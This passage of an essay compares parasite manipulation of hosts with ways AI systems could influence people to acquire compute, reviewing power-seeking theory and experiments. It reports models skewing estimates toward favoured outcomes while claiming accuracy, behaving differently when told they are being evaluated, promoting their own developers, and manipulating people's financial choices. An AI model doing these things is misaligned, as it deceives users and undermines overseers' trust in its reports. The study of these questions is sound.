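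When the toads could choose between warm and cool places, those that kept their worms reached a body temperature of about 31 °C, while the other groups settled at about 20 °C. Toads with worms left 83% of their droppings in their water dish, compared with 26% for the others. In the wild, toads with worms defecated an average of 14 metres from the water, compared with 36 metres for dewormed toads.

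Finnerty and colleagues then tested whether these habits helped the worms. Droppings from hot toads contained 162 larvae per gram, and droppings from cool toads contained 115. After three days on moist sand, 183 larvae per gram of droppings were still alive, compared with 12 on dry sand.

The changes disappeared along with the worms, so they were not lasting damage from the infection. Finnerty and colleagues consider manipulation the best explanation. They argue that general illness would make toads sluggish, not make them seek warmth and water. They also argue that a fever should harm the parasite, but warm toads shed more larvae. However, they kept toads at each temperature for only three days, so prolonged warmth might still harm the worms.

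The preference for wet places could also be host compensation. Infected toads produced droppings with 15% more water, and Finnerty and colleagues acknowledge that the toads may stay near water to replace what they lose. The radio-tracking results fit both compensation and manipulation. In dry weather, infected toads sheltered closer to the water than dewormed ones, but there was no clear difference after heavy rain had soaked the whole area. The rain would have removed the reason to stay near the lagoon, whether the toad needed water or the worm needed moist soil.

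Toads with more worms chose warmer places and produced wetter droppings, but they were no more likely to defecate in water. These graded responses don't distinguish manipulation from compensation either, because compensation could also produce a graded response, as it did in the water fleas.

### Putting two parasites in conflict

Two parasites in the same host sometimes benefit from opposite host behaviour. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* starts life in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, and must then get into a stickleback. For roughly its first eleven days it cannot survive in a fish, so it benefits if the copepod avoids notice by keeping still. Once it can infect a fish, it benefits if a fish eats the copepod.

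Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, infected copepods with one tapeworm and, a week later, with another. For several days, each copepod carried one tapeworm that was ready to move to its next host and one that was not. The researchers dropped the copepods' container by 3 millimetres to imitate a failed predator attack and recorded how much each copepod moved.

A young tapeworm on its own made its copepod much less active. Copepods with one young and one older tapeworm were about as active as those with only an older one, although they should have been moderately active if both tapeworms had kept their usual effects. Because the older tapeworm is larger, Hafer and Milinski repeated the experiment with one older tapeworm and two young ones that together had about the same volume as the older one. The young tapeworms still had no detectable effect.

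Hafer and Milinski conclude that the older tapeworm suppresses the younger one's influence, which they call sabotage. Ordinary illness does not easily explain the result, because an additional parasite should make a sick copepod sicker, and here it made the copepod more active. But copepods with only an older tapeworm were not significantly more active than uninfected ones, so the older tapeworm seems to have restored normal behaviour rather than made the copepod unusually reckless. The older tapeworm also always arrived first, so it could have altered the copepod's immune response before the younger one arrived. The researchers say they do not know whether the immune system is involved.

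In *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, Hafer and Milinski (2016) added a roundworm that also has to pass from copepods to fish. A roundworm that was ready to pass to a fish completely cancelled the effect of a younger roundworm or tapeworm. A tapeworm that was ready to do so only partly reduced the effect of a young roundworm. Different species may change behaviour by different means, which would make it harder for one to interfere with another.

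The same design produced a different kind of result in sticklebacks, the tapeworm's next host. *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism* (Hafer and Milinski, 2015) tested whether a parasite changes the fish's behaviour directly or by draining its energy, since a hungry fish takes more risks. The results supported energy drain, the mechanism in the model by Jensen and colleagues, as did a further experiment with hungry and well-fed fish. So biologists cannot assume that what they learn about a parasite species in one host applies to the next.

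### The missing manipulation factor

Most of these experiments leave open what the parasite does inside its host. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, break manipulation down into five steps:

1. The parasite establishes itself in the host.
2. A source in the parasite, such as a gland or an enzyme, releases a manipulation factor.
3. The factor acts on one or more of the host's physiological systems.
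4. This causes a molecular change in the host, such as a rise in a hormone.
5. The host's behaviour changes in a way that increases the parasite's fitness.

Researchers have usually studied the parasite's arrival and the changes in the host, but not the two steps that would connect them. In rats with *Toxoplasma*, for example, the testes produce more testosterone, chemical marks on the DNA change in a part of the brain called the amygdala, and the rats lose their aversion to cats. Testosterone seems to matter, because Tong and colleagues report that castration prevents the change in behaviour and that testosterone delivered into the brain produces similar effects. But this evidence does not show what raised the hormone, and Tong and colleagues note that researchers had not identified the parasite genes or proteins responsible.

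Until biologists identify a manipulation factor, a molecular change in the host could also be part of an immune response or the body's attempt to return to its normal state. Herbison and colleagues compare this to knowing that smoking raises dopamine in the brain without knowing that nicotine exists. They accept that correlations can suggest where to look, but they want biologists to start from the parasite and follow its products into the host.

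Biologists consider the jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, one of the best-understood cases of one animal manipulating another. The wasp injects venom directly into a cockroach's brain. A toxin in the venom makes nerve cells that use the signalling chemical octopamine fire far less often. The cockroach then stops walking of its own accord, and the wasp can lead it to a burrow. An immune response or general sickness is a poor explanation, because biologists can trace the change from the wasp's venom gland to the cockroach's nerve cells to its behaviour.

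For less accessible parasites, Herbison and colleagues suggest looking for genes that the parasite switches on when its host's behaviour changes. Many genes in *Schistocephalus solidus* change activity as it moves from a stickleback to a bird, and some of their products might be manipulation factors. The approach works best if manipulation begins at a definite time, but they warn that it might build up gradually from early in the infection.

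Finding a manipulation factor would show how a parasite acts on its host, but not always why the parasite has that effect. The viral gene *egt* encodes an enzyme that disables a known hormone, but biologists still do not know whether the enzyme makes caterpillars climb or only keeps them alive, or whether it evolved because of the climbing.

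## How an AI system could come to seek resources through people

Biologists dispute why *egt* evolved, but they agree that natural selection could have produced it. Nobody can assume that a comparable process is at work in AI. A goal, a training reward or selection among systems would have to connect a model's advice with the resources that the advice brings. There may be no such connection, because institutions can gradually come to use more compute without any AI system directing them to.

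### Compute as an instrumental goal

A system that plans could seek compute because compute helps with whatever else it pursues. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems would tend to seek resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks, such as money, because it helps with a further aim. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are *convergent*, meaning that they help with many final goals in many situations, and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples include survival, better technology and resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous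 statement about prime numbers, turns the whole planet into computers to do it.

Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, used the idea in a longer argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. A much weaker claim is enough here, because a system that nudged boards into buying 5% more chips would exert resource-directed influence even if nobody lost control of anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists two relevant subgoals, acquiring tools and resources, and convincing other agents to do what the system wants. A system that cannot order chips itself would have to combine them by convincing people to buy the chips.

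As in host manipulation, a planning system's influence on people would exist because of the resources it brings. But a worm cannot plan, and its effect on a cricket evolved because it worked for the worm's ancestors. A planning system could persuade a board in a way no earlier system had tried, and drop that approach as soon as it stopped working. It would also need information that a worm doesn't, such as that its forecasts affect orders and that the new chips would serve its goal. The chips may arrive after the developer has replaced the model, in which case the model would have reason to seek them only if its successors would use them for a goal it shares.

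### What the theorem counts

Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics. They describe an agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, with a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy collects the most total reward. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.

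They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve whatever goal it might have from there:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from that state − reward for being there already)

The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can move freely between two states, it can settle in the better one, so the power of each state is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

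To show that agents would tend to choose power, Turner and colleagues count the ways of rearranging rewards among states. Suppose a patient agent has to choose between shutdown and a room with two states, and that shutdown and the two room states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A state in the room has the highest reward in four of the six possible orders, so most orders favour the room. Turner and colleagues also prove a general version. If one action leaves open a copy of every option that another action does, plus additional options, most reward functions favour keeping the additional options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown.

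The proof assumes that the agent follows an exactly optimal policy and can see the full state of its environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can see only part of the state. They also count every arrangement of rewards equally, although developers try to choose good ones. Even under these assumptions, they found an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions.

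The theorem does not cover the accumulation of resources, the omission that matters most for purchases of compute. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorem also does not cover persuasion, because the model includes no people.

### What the critics deny

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that resources would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly argues that a billionaire's wealth would be useful, but that seeking it takes time and may fail. An AI system that slants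 its forecasts to gain resources might likewise be replaced by a more accurate competitor.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, so part of the argument does not apply to a system that slightly inflates a chip order. The objections to the theorem apply to such smaller cases too. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and another. But in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument about shutdown depends on that number.

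Thorstad also denies that rearranging an agent's values tells us much about the agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. Harm is hardly more likely just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Similarly, training does not set an AI's values by shuffling them. Thorstad adds that language models understand instructions much better than the simple game-playing agents in many well-known examples of misdirected goals. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict how it acts during a long task.

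Gallow argues that even if an AI system's desires were random, they would have no general bias towards resources. In the argument, each way the world could turn out has a random degree of desirability, and no outcome is favoured in advance. In a one-off choice between any two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. For example, it is as likely to prefer recommending 12,000 chips as recommending 20,000, because nothing in the random draw connects chips with what it wants.

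Choices made in sequence are different. An agent that can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for later prizes will probably wait, because one of the many later prizes is likely to suit it better. Gallow therefore finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many situations, towards keeping one's desires unchanged. But a bias towards having later choices isn't a bias towards safety or wealth. In one of Gallow's examples, this bias favours Russian roulette over a safe option, because each survivor gets to choose again. Buying more chips might also open some options for an AI system and close others, for instance by using up money that a company could have spent on research.

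Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies that the argument for convergence still contains some truth. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. Suppose one path lets an agent achieve everything it could on another, with room to spare in every direction. Any agent that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of outcomes) will choose the more powerful path, even at a small risk, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute could provide such power, but calls this link more tenuous than the one for survival or information, because it assumes that resources help with any goal.

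Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. If three outcomes are perfect and one is terrible, the agent should rule out the terrible one, which makes a perfect outcome certain, while the other option gives at most a 5/6 chance. If one is perfect and three are worthless, it should raise the probability of the perfect one to 1/2, since ruling out a worthless one would only raise it to 1/3. So an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't predict which kind of control it will prefer.

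Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict relatively little where many parties compete and seeking power is risky. An AI adviser that helps a company decide how many chips to buy is in the second situation, so even this partial defence of the idea gives little reason to expect slanted advice on any particular order.

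Philosophers still disagree about the foundations of the instrumental convergence argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions Gallow's objection but still builds on convergence.

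### What training rewards

Training can make a model more likely to give advice that brings in resources because such advice scored well, even if the model does not plan. Researchers analyse this possibility with *causal influence diagrams*, which use arrows to show what affects what. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for everything else. To find out whether the system could gain by changing something, they look for a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the reward.

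Consider an adviser whose reward is the user's approval. The user is a manager who reads a demand forecast, rates it and later orders chips:

forecast → manager's reaction → approval → reward

manager's reaction → chip order

The manager's reaction is on the path to the reward, so training could favour forecasts that please the manager, whether by being useful or by being flattering. No arrow leads from the chip order to the reward, so if pleasing forecasts also lead to larger orders, that influence is a by-product.

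Now suppose that the reward depends on how much compute the company buys:

forecast → manager's reaction → chip order → reward

Training could now favour forecasts because they lead the manager to order more. If training strengthens this tendency, the influence on the manager is resource-directed. Removing the arrow from the order to the reward and retraining the model would test this.

Real training can blur the difference. If the manager rates the forecast a year later, the purchase itself may affect the rating, since people who have spent a lot often want to believe they were well advised. That adds an arrow from the chip order to approval, so a reward that looks harmless depends partly on purchases. A reward for customers' continued use could have the same effect, as in the invented example of the forecasting supplier.

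A path in the diagram also shows only an incentive, and training may not produce the behaviour. Training usually relies on many thousands of scored outputs, while a company may order chips only a few times a year. Similarly, a commenter on the essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that to reward a chatbot for slowly changing its users' personalities, a developer would have to combine scores from many conversations or include how much people used the chatbot months later. A path doesn't imply dishonesty either, because the same reward would favour accuracy if accurate forecasts led to the largest orders.

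Like natural selection, training can preserve a useful effect that nobody intended. But a parasite's fitness always depends on its descendants, while developers can choose what to reward, including low use of compute. A data centre gives a model no advantage in training unless it affects the model's score. Developers can also change the reward when they notice a problem, though this may not solve it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising visible power-seeking could reward subtler forms. Similarly, a developer that penalised obviously inflated forecasts might end up with a model that inflated forecasts only where nobody checked.

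### Which systems people copy

Selection could also act on whole systems after training. Natural selection requires things to vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of them. Companies run more copies of AI systems that attract spending and retire systems that do not. Suppose two models start with equal compute, and one gains 10% each quarter while the other gains nothing. After two years, the growing model has about 68% of their combined compute.

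This does not show that selection favoured a slant towards larger orders. The growing model may write better code, and any slant in its forecasts may have spread along with that ability. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and it is the selective version of by-product influence. Showing that selection favoured the slant itself would require comparing models that differ in the slant but are otherwise equally useful.

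It is also unclear what is being copied. *Persona Parasitology* discusses AI personas that seem to spread when users share text that produces similar personas in other conversations. It argues that what replicates is the pattern of information that produces the persona, much as a virus produces a symptom, rather than the persona itself. This pattern can exist in both models and people. On this view, a persona's friendliness is little evidence about the pattern behind it. The persona might express a sincere wish for cooperation while the pattern spreads by exploiting people, because selection depends on how well the pattern spreads, not on what the persona expresses.

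Purchases of computing resources could benefit at least three kinds of replicator. One is the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, since more chips allow more copies of them to run. Another is a model family, if developers reuse the data and methods behind models that sold well. A third is a pattern of text, which can spread through users' posts, messages between AI systems and the training data of later models. A pattern of text benefits less directly from more chips than weights do, because it mainly needs people or systems that pass it on. The argument of *Persona Parasitology* therefore doesn't imply that such patterns would encourage people to build data centres.

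Another commenter on the essay objects that AI systems don't evolve by Darwinian selection. Developers produce them by *gradient descent*, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors or raise its reward. Copying the weights introduces no mutations for selection to work on, and the copies don't produce offspring. The commenter prefers an economic comparison that would again make planning the explanation, since a capable system could adopt parasitic tactics when they served its goals and drop them when they didn't.

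Selection can happen without genes, so it could still shape AI models even though the objection rules out a close analogy between copied weights and genes. A developer trains several versions of a model, customers prefer one, and the developer reuses that version's data and methods to train the next model. This process has variation, inheritance and unequal success, even though engineers create the variation on purpose. A reply in the discussion of the essay compares it to cultural selection. People kept ways of preparing food that worked, without knowing why, and a company could keep a training method because the resulting model sold well, without knowing that the method had made the model overstate demand.

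Market selection is nevertheless a weak explanation for a general slant towards compute. Advice to buy more chips benefits every model that could run on them, including competitors' models. Selection favours traits that help a model more than its rivals, so it should more strongly favour a model that persuades customers to use more of that model. Promoting compute and promoting the model itself would be hard to tell apart in a company that runs only one supplier's systems, but if a company chooses between suppliers for each task, much of the benefit of promoting compute in general would go to rivals.

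Selection has few generations to act on because developers replace models within months or a few years, and they make large deliberate changes between generations. *Persona Parasitology* lists frequent replacement and human control among the differences from biology. It adds that information patterns can recombine freely and that language models have something like reasoning, which might let a pattern adapt faster than mutation would.

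### Drift without a manipulator

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system trying to gain it. It argues that the economy serves people partly because it depends on them as workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. If AI systems take over most work, the economy will depend less on people, and money will no longer flow mainly to workers.

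Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change. AI systems may come to make faster and better decisions about investments and suppliers, so companies that insist on close human oversight would fall behind. Companies also have less reason to train people for work they expect AI to do, which makes them more dependent on AI later. Eventually, most economic activity could serve AI operations, including building vast computing infrastructure, while GDP continues to grow. This could happen even if every decision were rational and no AI system aimed at the result.

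A race between two companies shows how compute could grow in this way. Suppose each earns a profit of 10 if neither expands its data centres. If only one expands, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both expand, each earns 7. Each company earns more by expanding, whatever its rival does, so both expand and earn less than if neither had. AI systems get more hardware without having advised anyone.

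This resembles the passive manipulation that Starks proposed for paper wasps, in which the parasite benefits from a response the host already had. Companies matched their rivals' investments long before language models existed. The counterpart of the nylon implant would be another technology that was expected to bring the same advantage but could not give advice. If companies raced to buy it just as eagerly, that would be evidence against any special influence by AI systems.

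But even a parasite that manipulates its host passively has to infect it first, whereas the prospect of profitable AI can be enough to start a race between companies. Such a race is human-driven expansion, because no AI system's output has altered anyone's judgement. It becomes by-product influence if the companies expand because they rely on AI forecasts that overstate demand. If they let AI systems place the orders, there may be no human judgement to alter in individual orders. The questions are then why people handed the decision over and why the system orders as much as it does.

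Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future and say that individual people still guide most economic activity. Competition could also work against the drift. A company that bought too many chips on bad AI advice would lose money, giving its rivals reason to ignore such advice. This protection is weaker if competitors all use similar models and overspend together, because none falls behind the others.

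### Where the parasite comparison breaks down

People design AI systems, whereas a cricket has no influence over how a horsehair worm develops. This makes it easier to find out why an AI system behaves as it does, because a developer can change a reward or remove training data and compare the results, much as biologists deleted *egt* and put it back. But the people who design the system are often not the ones who buy the chips. A supplier that charges by use profits when a customer expands, so it may tolerate or even encourage a slant that the customer would want to remove. There is no such third party in the case of the worm and the cricket, and the supplier's interests can explain a slant even if the AI system has no goal.

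An AI system can also change a decision by giving people a good reason, so larger orders for compute or energy after AI advice are not a sign of error or deceit. True advice can still be aimed at acquiring resources, for instance if the system selects the facts that favour expansion.

Finally, the AI system and its customer may both gain, so the stricter definition of manipulation, which requires harm to the host, would be of little use here. A customer who profits from more compute will probably keep paying for the system that recommended it. *Persona Parasitology* makes a similar prediction about personas that depend on long relationships with their users, since ruining the user would end the relationship. Resource-directed influence could therefore last longest where customers benefit from it, and customer complaints would be a poor way to detect it.

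These arguments provide a *prior probability*, an estimate of how likely resource-directed influence is before anyone examines a particular system or purchase. This prior is itself uncertain, because Gallow and Tarsney represent ignorance with random goals, but developers do not choose training data and rewards at random. Gallow concludes that we need to investigate what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Researchers have begun to look for instrumental behaviour directly. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) introduces a benchmark that gives AI agents ordinary computer tasks and measures how often they resist shutdown or acquire resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines versions of a language model saved at different points in its training.

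Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of an explanation by how much more likely an observation is if the explanation is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of resource-directed influence on the invented company's order are 1 to 49 (a 2% probability). An order for 20,000 chips is equally likely under each of the three explanations as the example describes them, so it leaves the probability at 2%. Suppose investigators then find that the model overstates demand for chips but not for delivery vans, and that this is ten times as likely if there is resource-directed influence as if there is not. The odds rise to 10 to 49, and the probability to about 17%.

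## Controlled experiments on AI advice and persuasion

The forecasting model in the invented example overstated demand for chips but not for vans. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for a real model, but researchers have run a similar test of whether language models overrate AI itself.

### Whether models overrate AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, ran three experiments on the same 11 models. In the first, they used 100 prompts, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", to ask each model for five ranked recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers or startups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about studies and startups, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

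Trabelsi and colleagues call this result *prominence* rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list. An adviser who left AI out in 2026 might be biased. The prompts may also have raised the figure, since they all asked for the best or most promising options at the moment. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a concurrent study, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

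The other two experiments could show bias because they compared the models' estimates with official figures. For the second, the researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs from US Department of Labor records by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models saw each job's title and basic details and estimated its salary. On average, they overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. After adjustment for the matching, the gap was 7.5 percentage points. It was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

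The researchers then took 495 pairs of matched jobs and swapped their titles, leaving all other details unchanged. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, but the recorded salaries of the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher than those of their partners. The models therefore overstated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 divided by 1.027). The swap shows that the title, rather than some hidden difference between the jobs, causes the change in predicted salary. But the researchers had to swap whole titles, so other words in them may account for part of the effect.

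The benchmark may also understate the premium, because the records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation and area, and employers may pay more than that. If they pay AI specialists more than other people in the same occupation, the true premium is larger than 2.7% and the models overestimate it by less than it appears.

The third experiment avoids this problem because it does not involve pay. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials college programmes had awarded in a year, given details such as the college's size and the previous year's total. Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI programmes with neighbouring ones, such as computer science and cybersecurity, using 304 yearly records for each group. The models overestimated awards in AI programmes by about 28% more than in the neighbouring ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). When the researchers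 kept only programmes with figures for the previous year, the gap fell to about 15% and was barely significant (p = 0.045).

The models overrated AI more than computer science, which simple enthusiasm for technology would not predict, so the tilt has some of the specificity that biologists look for. But it favours AI as a field rather than compute, and a student who chooses a degree in AI does not buy any chips. If the tilt existed because of the resources it brings, one might expect it to be strongest in investment advice, yet AI appeared least often in the investment lists. This is only weak evidence against a resource-directed tilt, because some of the investment questions asked about asset classes, and AI is not an asset class.

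### Where the tilt could come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several origins without testing them. Much of the models' training text associates AI with growth and promise. Developers tune models on human ratings, and raters may prefer answers that sound ambitious or agreeable. Developers also usually tell their models that they are AI assistants, which might make them favour AI. Finally, text written by models enters later models' training data and could reinforce any slant it has.

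Most of these would make the tilt a by-product, like the optimism of the forecasting model trained on analysts' reports. Human ratings would also make it a by-product, unless the ratings depended on what people bought.

The instruction to be an AI assistant cannot fully explain the recommendations, because in that experiment the *system message* (the instructions a model receives before the user's question) only told the models to answer directly and how to format the list. A model could still have learned during training to treat itself as an AI, and nobody has shown whether that affects its advice.

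The 11 models came from competing developers in several countries, and they all tilted the same way. This fits a shared cause, such as the mood of the period when people wrote the training text, better than it fits a reward that one company used. But models that learned from overlapping text may amount to fewer than 11 pieces of evidence, and Trabelsi and colleagues warn against counting them as independent replications.

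### Favoured companies and products

Models also favour products that bring them no benefit. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, collected 567,000 samples of investment advice from seven models that developers have since replaced. The models kept recommending the same few shares, especially Apple and Microsoft, and prompts meant to reduce the bias did not remove it. For the amounts invested in shares, the Gini index averaged 0.95, where 0 means a model recommends every product equally often and values near 1 mean a few products receive nearly everything. This concentration is not necessarily an error, because an adviser who weighted shares by market value would also put a great deal into Apple and Microsoft.

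*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports very limited evidence that six models favoured popular brands. The models often left out large, established brands, and they tended to favour expensive ones for cordless drills and hiking jackets.

Whoever deploys a model can also bias its advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which the system message hinted that one flight was sponsored. That flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open-weight models recommended it 47% of the time on average, and two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0%. An investigator who found that a model favoured larger chip orders would therefore have to read the supplier's instructions to the model before looking for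 a cause in its training.

In a 2025 paper cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, Laurito and co-authors found that language models favour text written by language models. This preference could bring AI systems more work, and so more compute, if models helped to choose between human and AI suppliers. But the effect would come from people delegating choices to models, not from models persuading people.

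A model's preference for its own developer would be more suspicious, because extra customers for that developer would mean more copies of its models. Market selection should also favour this preference over a general enthusiasm for compute. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the three companies' products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, and compared the rankings with the products' scores on performance benchmarks. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high, equivalent to one place higher in every fifth ranking. OpenAI's models promoted themselves the most.

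Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested a forecast that matters more for investment. A user says they are considering investing in a particular AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. The answer should not depend on the company, but three Claude models gave probabilities that were 2.3, 6.5 and 3.2 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was one of five others. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent difference. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability, by 1.2 points, when the company was Google.

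A model might have taken the question to be about the company's own prospects, which would make the name relevant. Betley and colleagues therefore also asked how likely it was that any company would use language models to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, and included a sceptical post that tagged one company in passing. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave a probability about 3 percentage points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini's was about 4 percentage points lower when it tagged Google.

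OpenAI's models showed the strongest self-promotion in Dubash and Friedler's rankings but were neutral here, and Gemini's bias changed direction between the two studies. Different model versions may explain some of this, but a stable aim of bringing in customers should show up more consistently across tasks. The sizes of the measured biases also need caution, because Betley and colleagues developed their tasks mostly by testing them on Claude models, which they warn could make Claude look worse than its rivals.

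Users would have had trouble noticing the slant. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in the bubble question but rarely said it had affected the estimate.

### Forecasts that depend on their consequences

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues bears directly on the functional question, though it doesn't involve AI companies. They asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said they had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause if it was not. In a second version, the good cause benefited if the estimate was below the threshold. The threshold was the model's own median answer to the question without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, its estimate would benefit the good cause about half the time.

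Estimates from the most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell there about 90% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6. Some models revised their estimate up or down as they reasoned until it crossed the threshold, and the Claude models often stated throughout that they were being accurate.

On this task, these models come close to being agents in the strict sense, because their estimates moved in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed the consequences. A language model can therefore skew an estimate towards an outcome it favours even when the user has asked for accuracy. This makes it more plausible that a model that favoured more compute could skew a demand forecast in the same way.

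The experiment does not show that any model favours more compute. The prompt also stated the consequence, whereas a model that forecasts demand may have no information about what its forecast will lead to. The bias fell for almost all the models tested when the researchers told them that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and it fell nearly to zero for one version of Claude.

### Whether AI advice changes beliefs and actions

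A slanted forecast can lead to more chips only if someone acts on it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. Some had a neutral assistant, some had one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and some had one with the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

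In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 28% according to the paper's results, or 36% according to its abstract. The list of tactics made almost no difference. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

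In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran separate experiments on public policy, health and finance with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They offered participants what looked like real money. In the financial experiments, 3,309 people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue for one of the funds, while others read equally one-sided cards.

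Among people who initially opposed the promoted fund, 35% moved most of the money into it after reading the cards. After a conversation, 62% did so if the model had only a hidden goal, and 65% if it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The participants then received a bonus of about a dollar or a pound (or a similar sum in rupees), which they could stake on their final allocation. After the cards, 52% staked it, compared with 60% and 62% after the conversations. The conversations therefore affected people's allocations much more than their willingness to stake money. The stake is also an imperfect measure of whether people followed the model's advice, because they staked the bonus on their own allocation whether or not it matched that advice. The higher staking rates may show only that talking to the model made people more confident.

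Results in finance did not carry over to the other subjects. Conversations did not significantly increase the share of people who gave up part of a bonus for a political donation or a trial of a health supplement. In the health experiments, the model without instructions to manipulate was slightly worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Explicit instructions to manipulate made the model use more manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy experiments, 30% of its replies contained such a tactic, compared with 9% when it had only a goal. But people's beliefs and actions on policy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Looking for manipulative language would therefore be a poor way to tell whether an AI system had influenced a purchase.

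The clearest evidence that AI can change behaviour comes from politics. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. Models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, while a control group talked to an AI about something neutral. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition, but only by about 8 pence per person.

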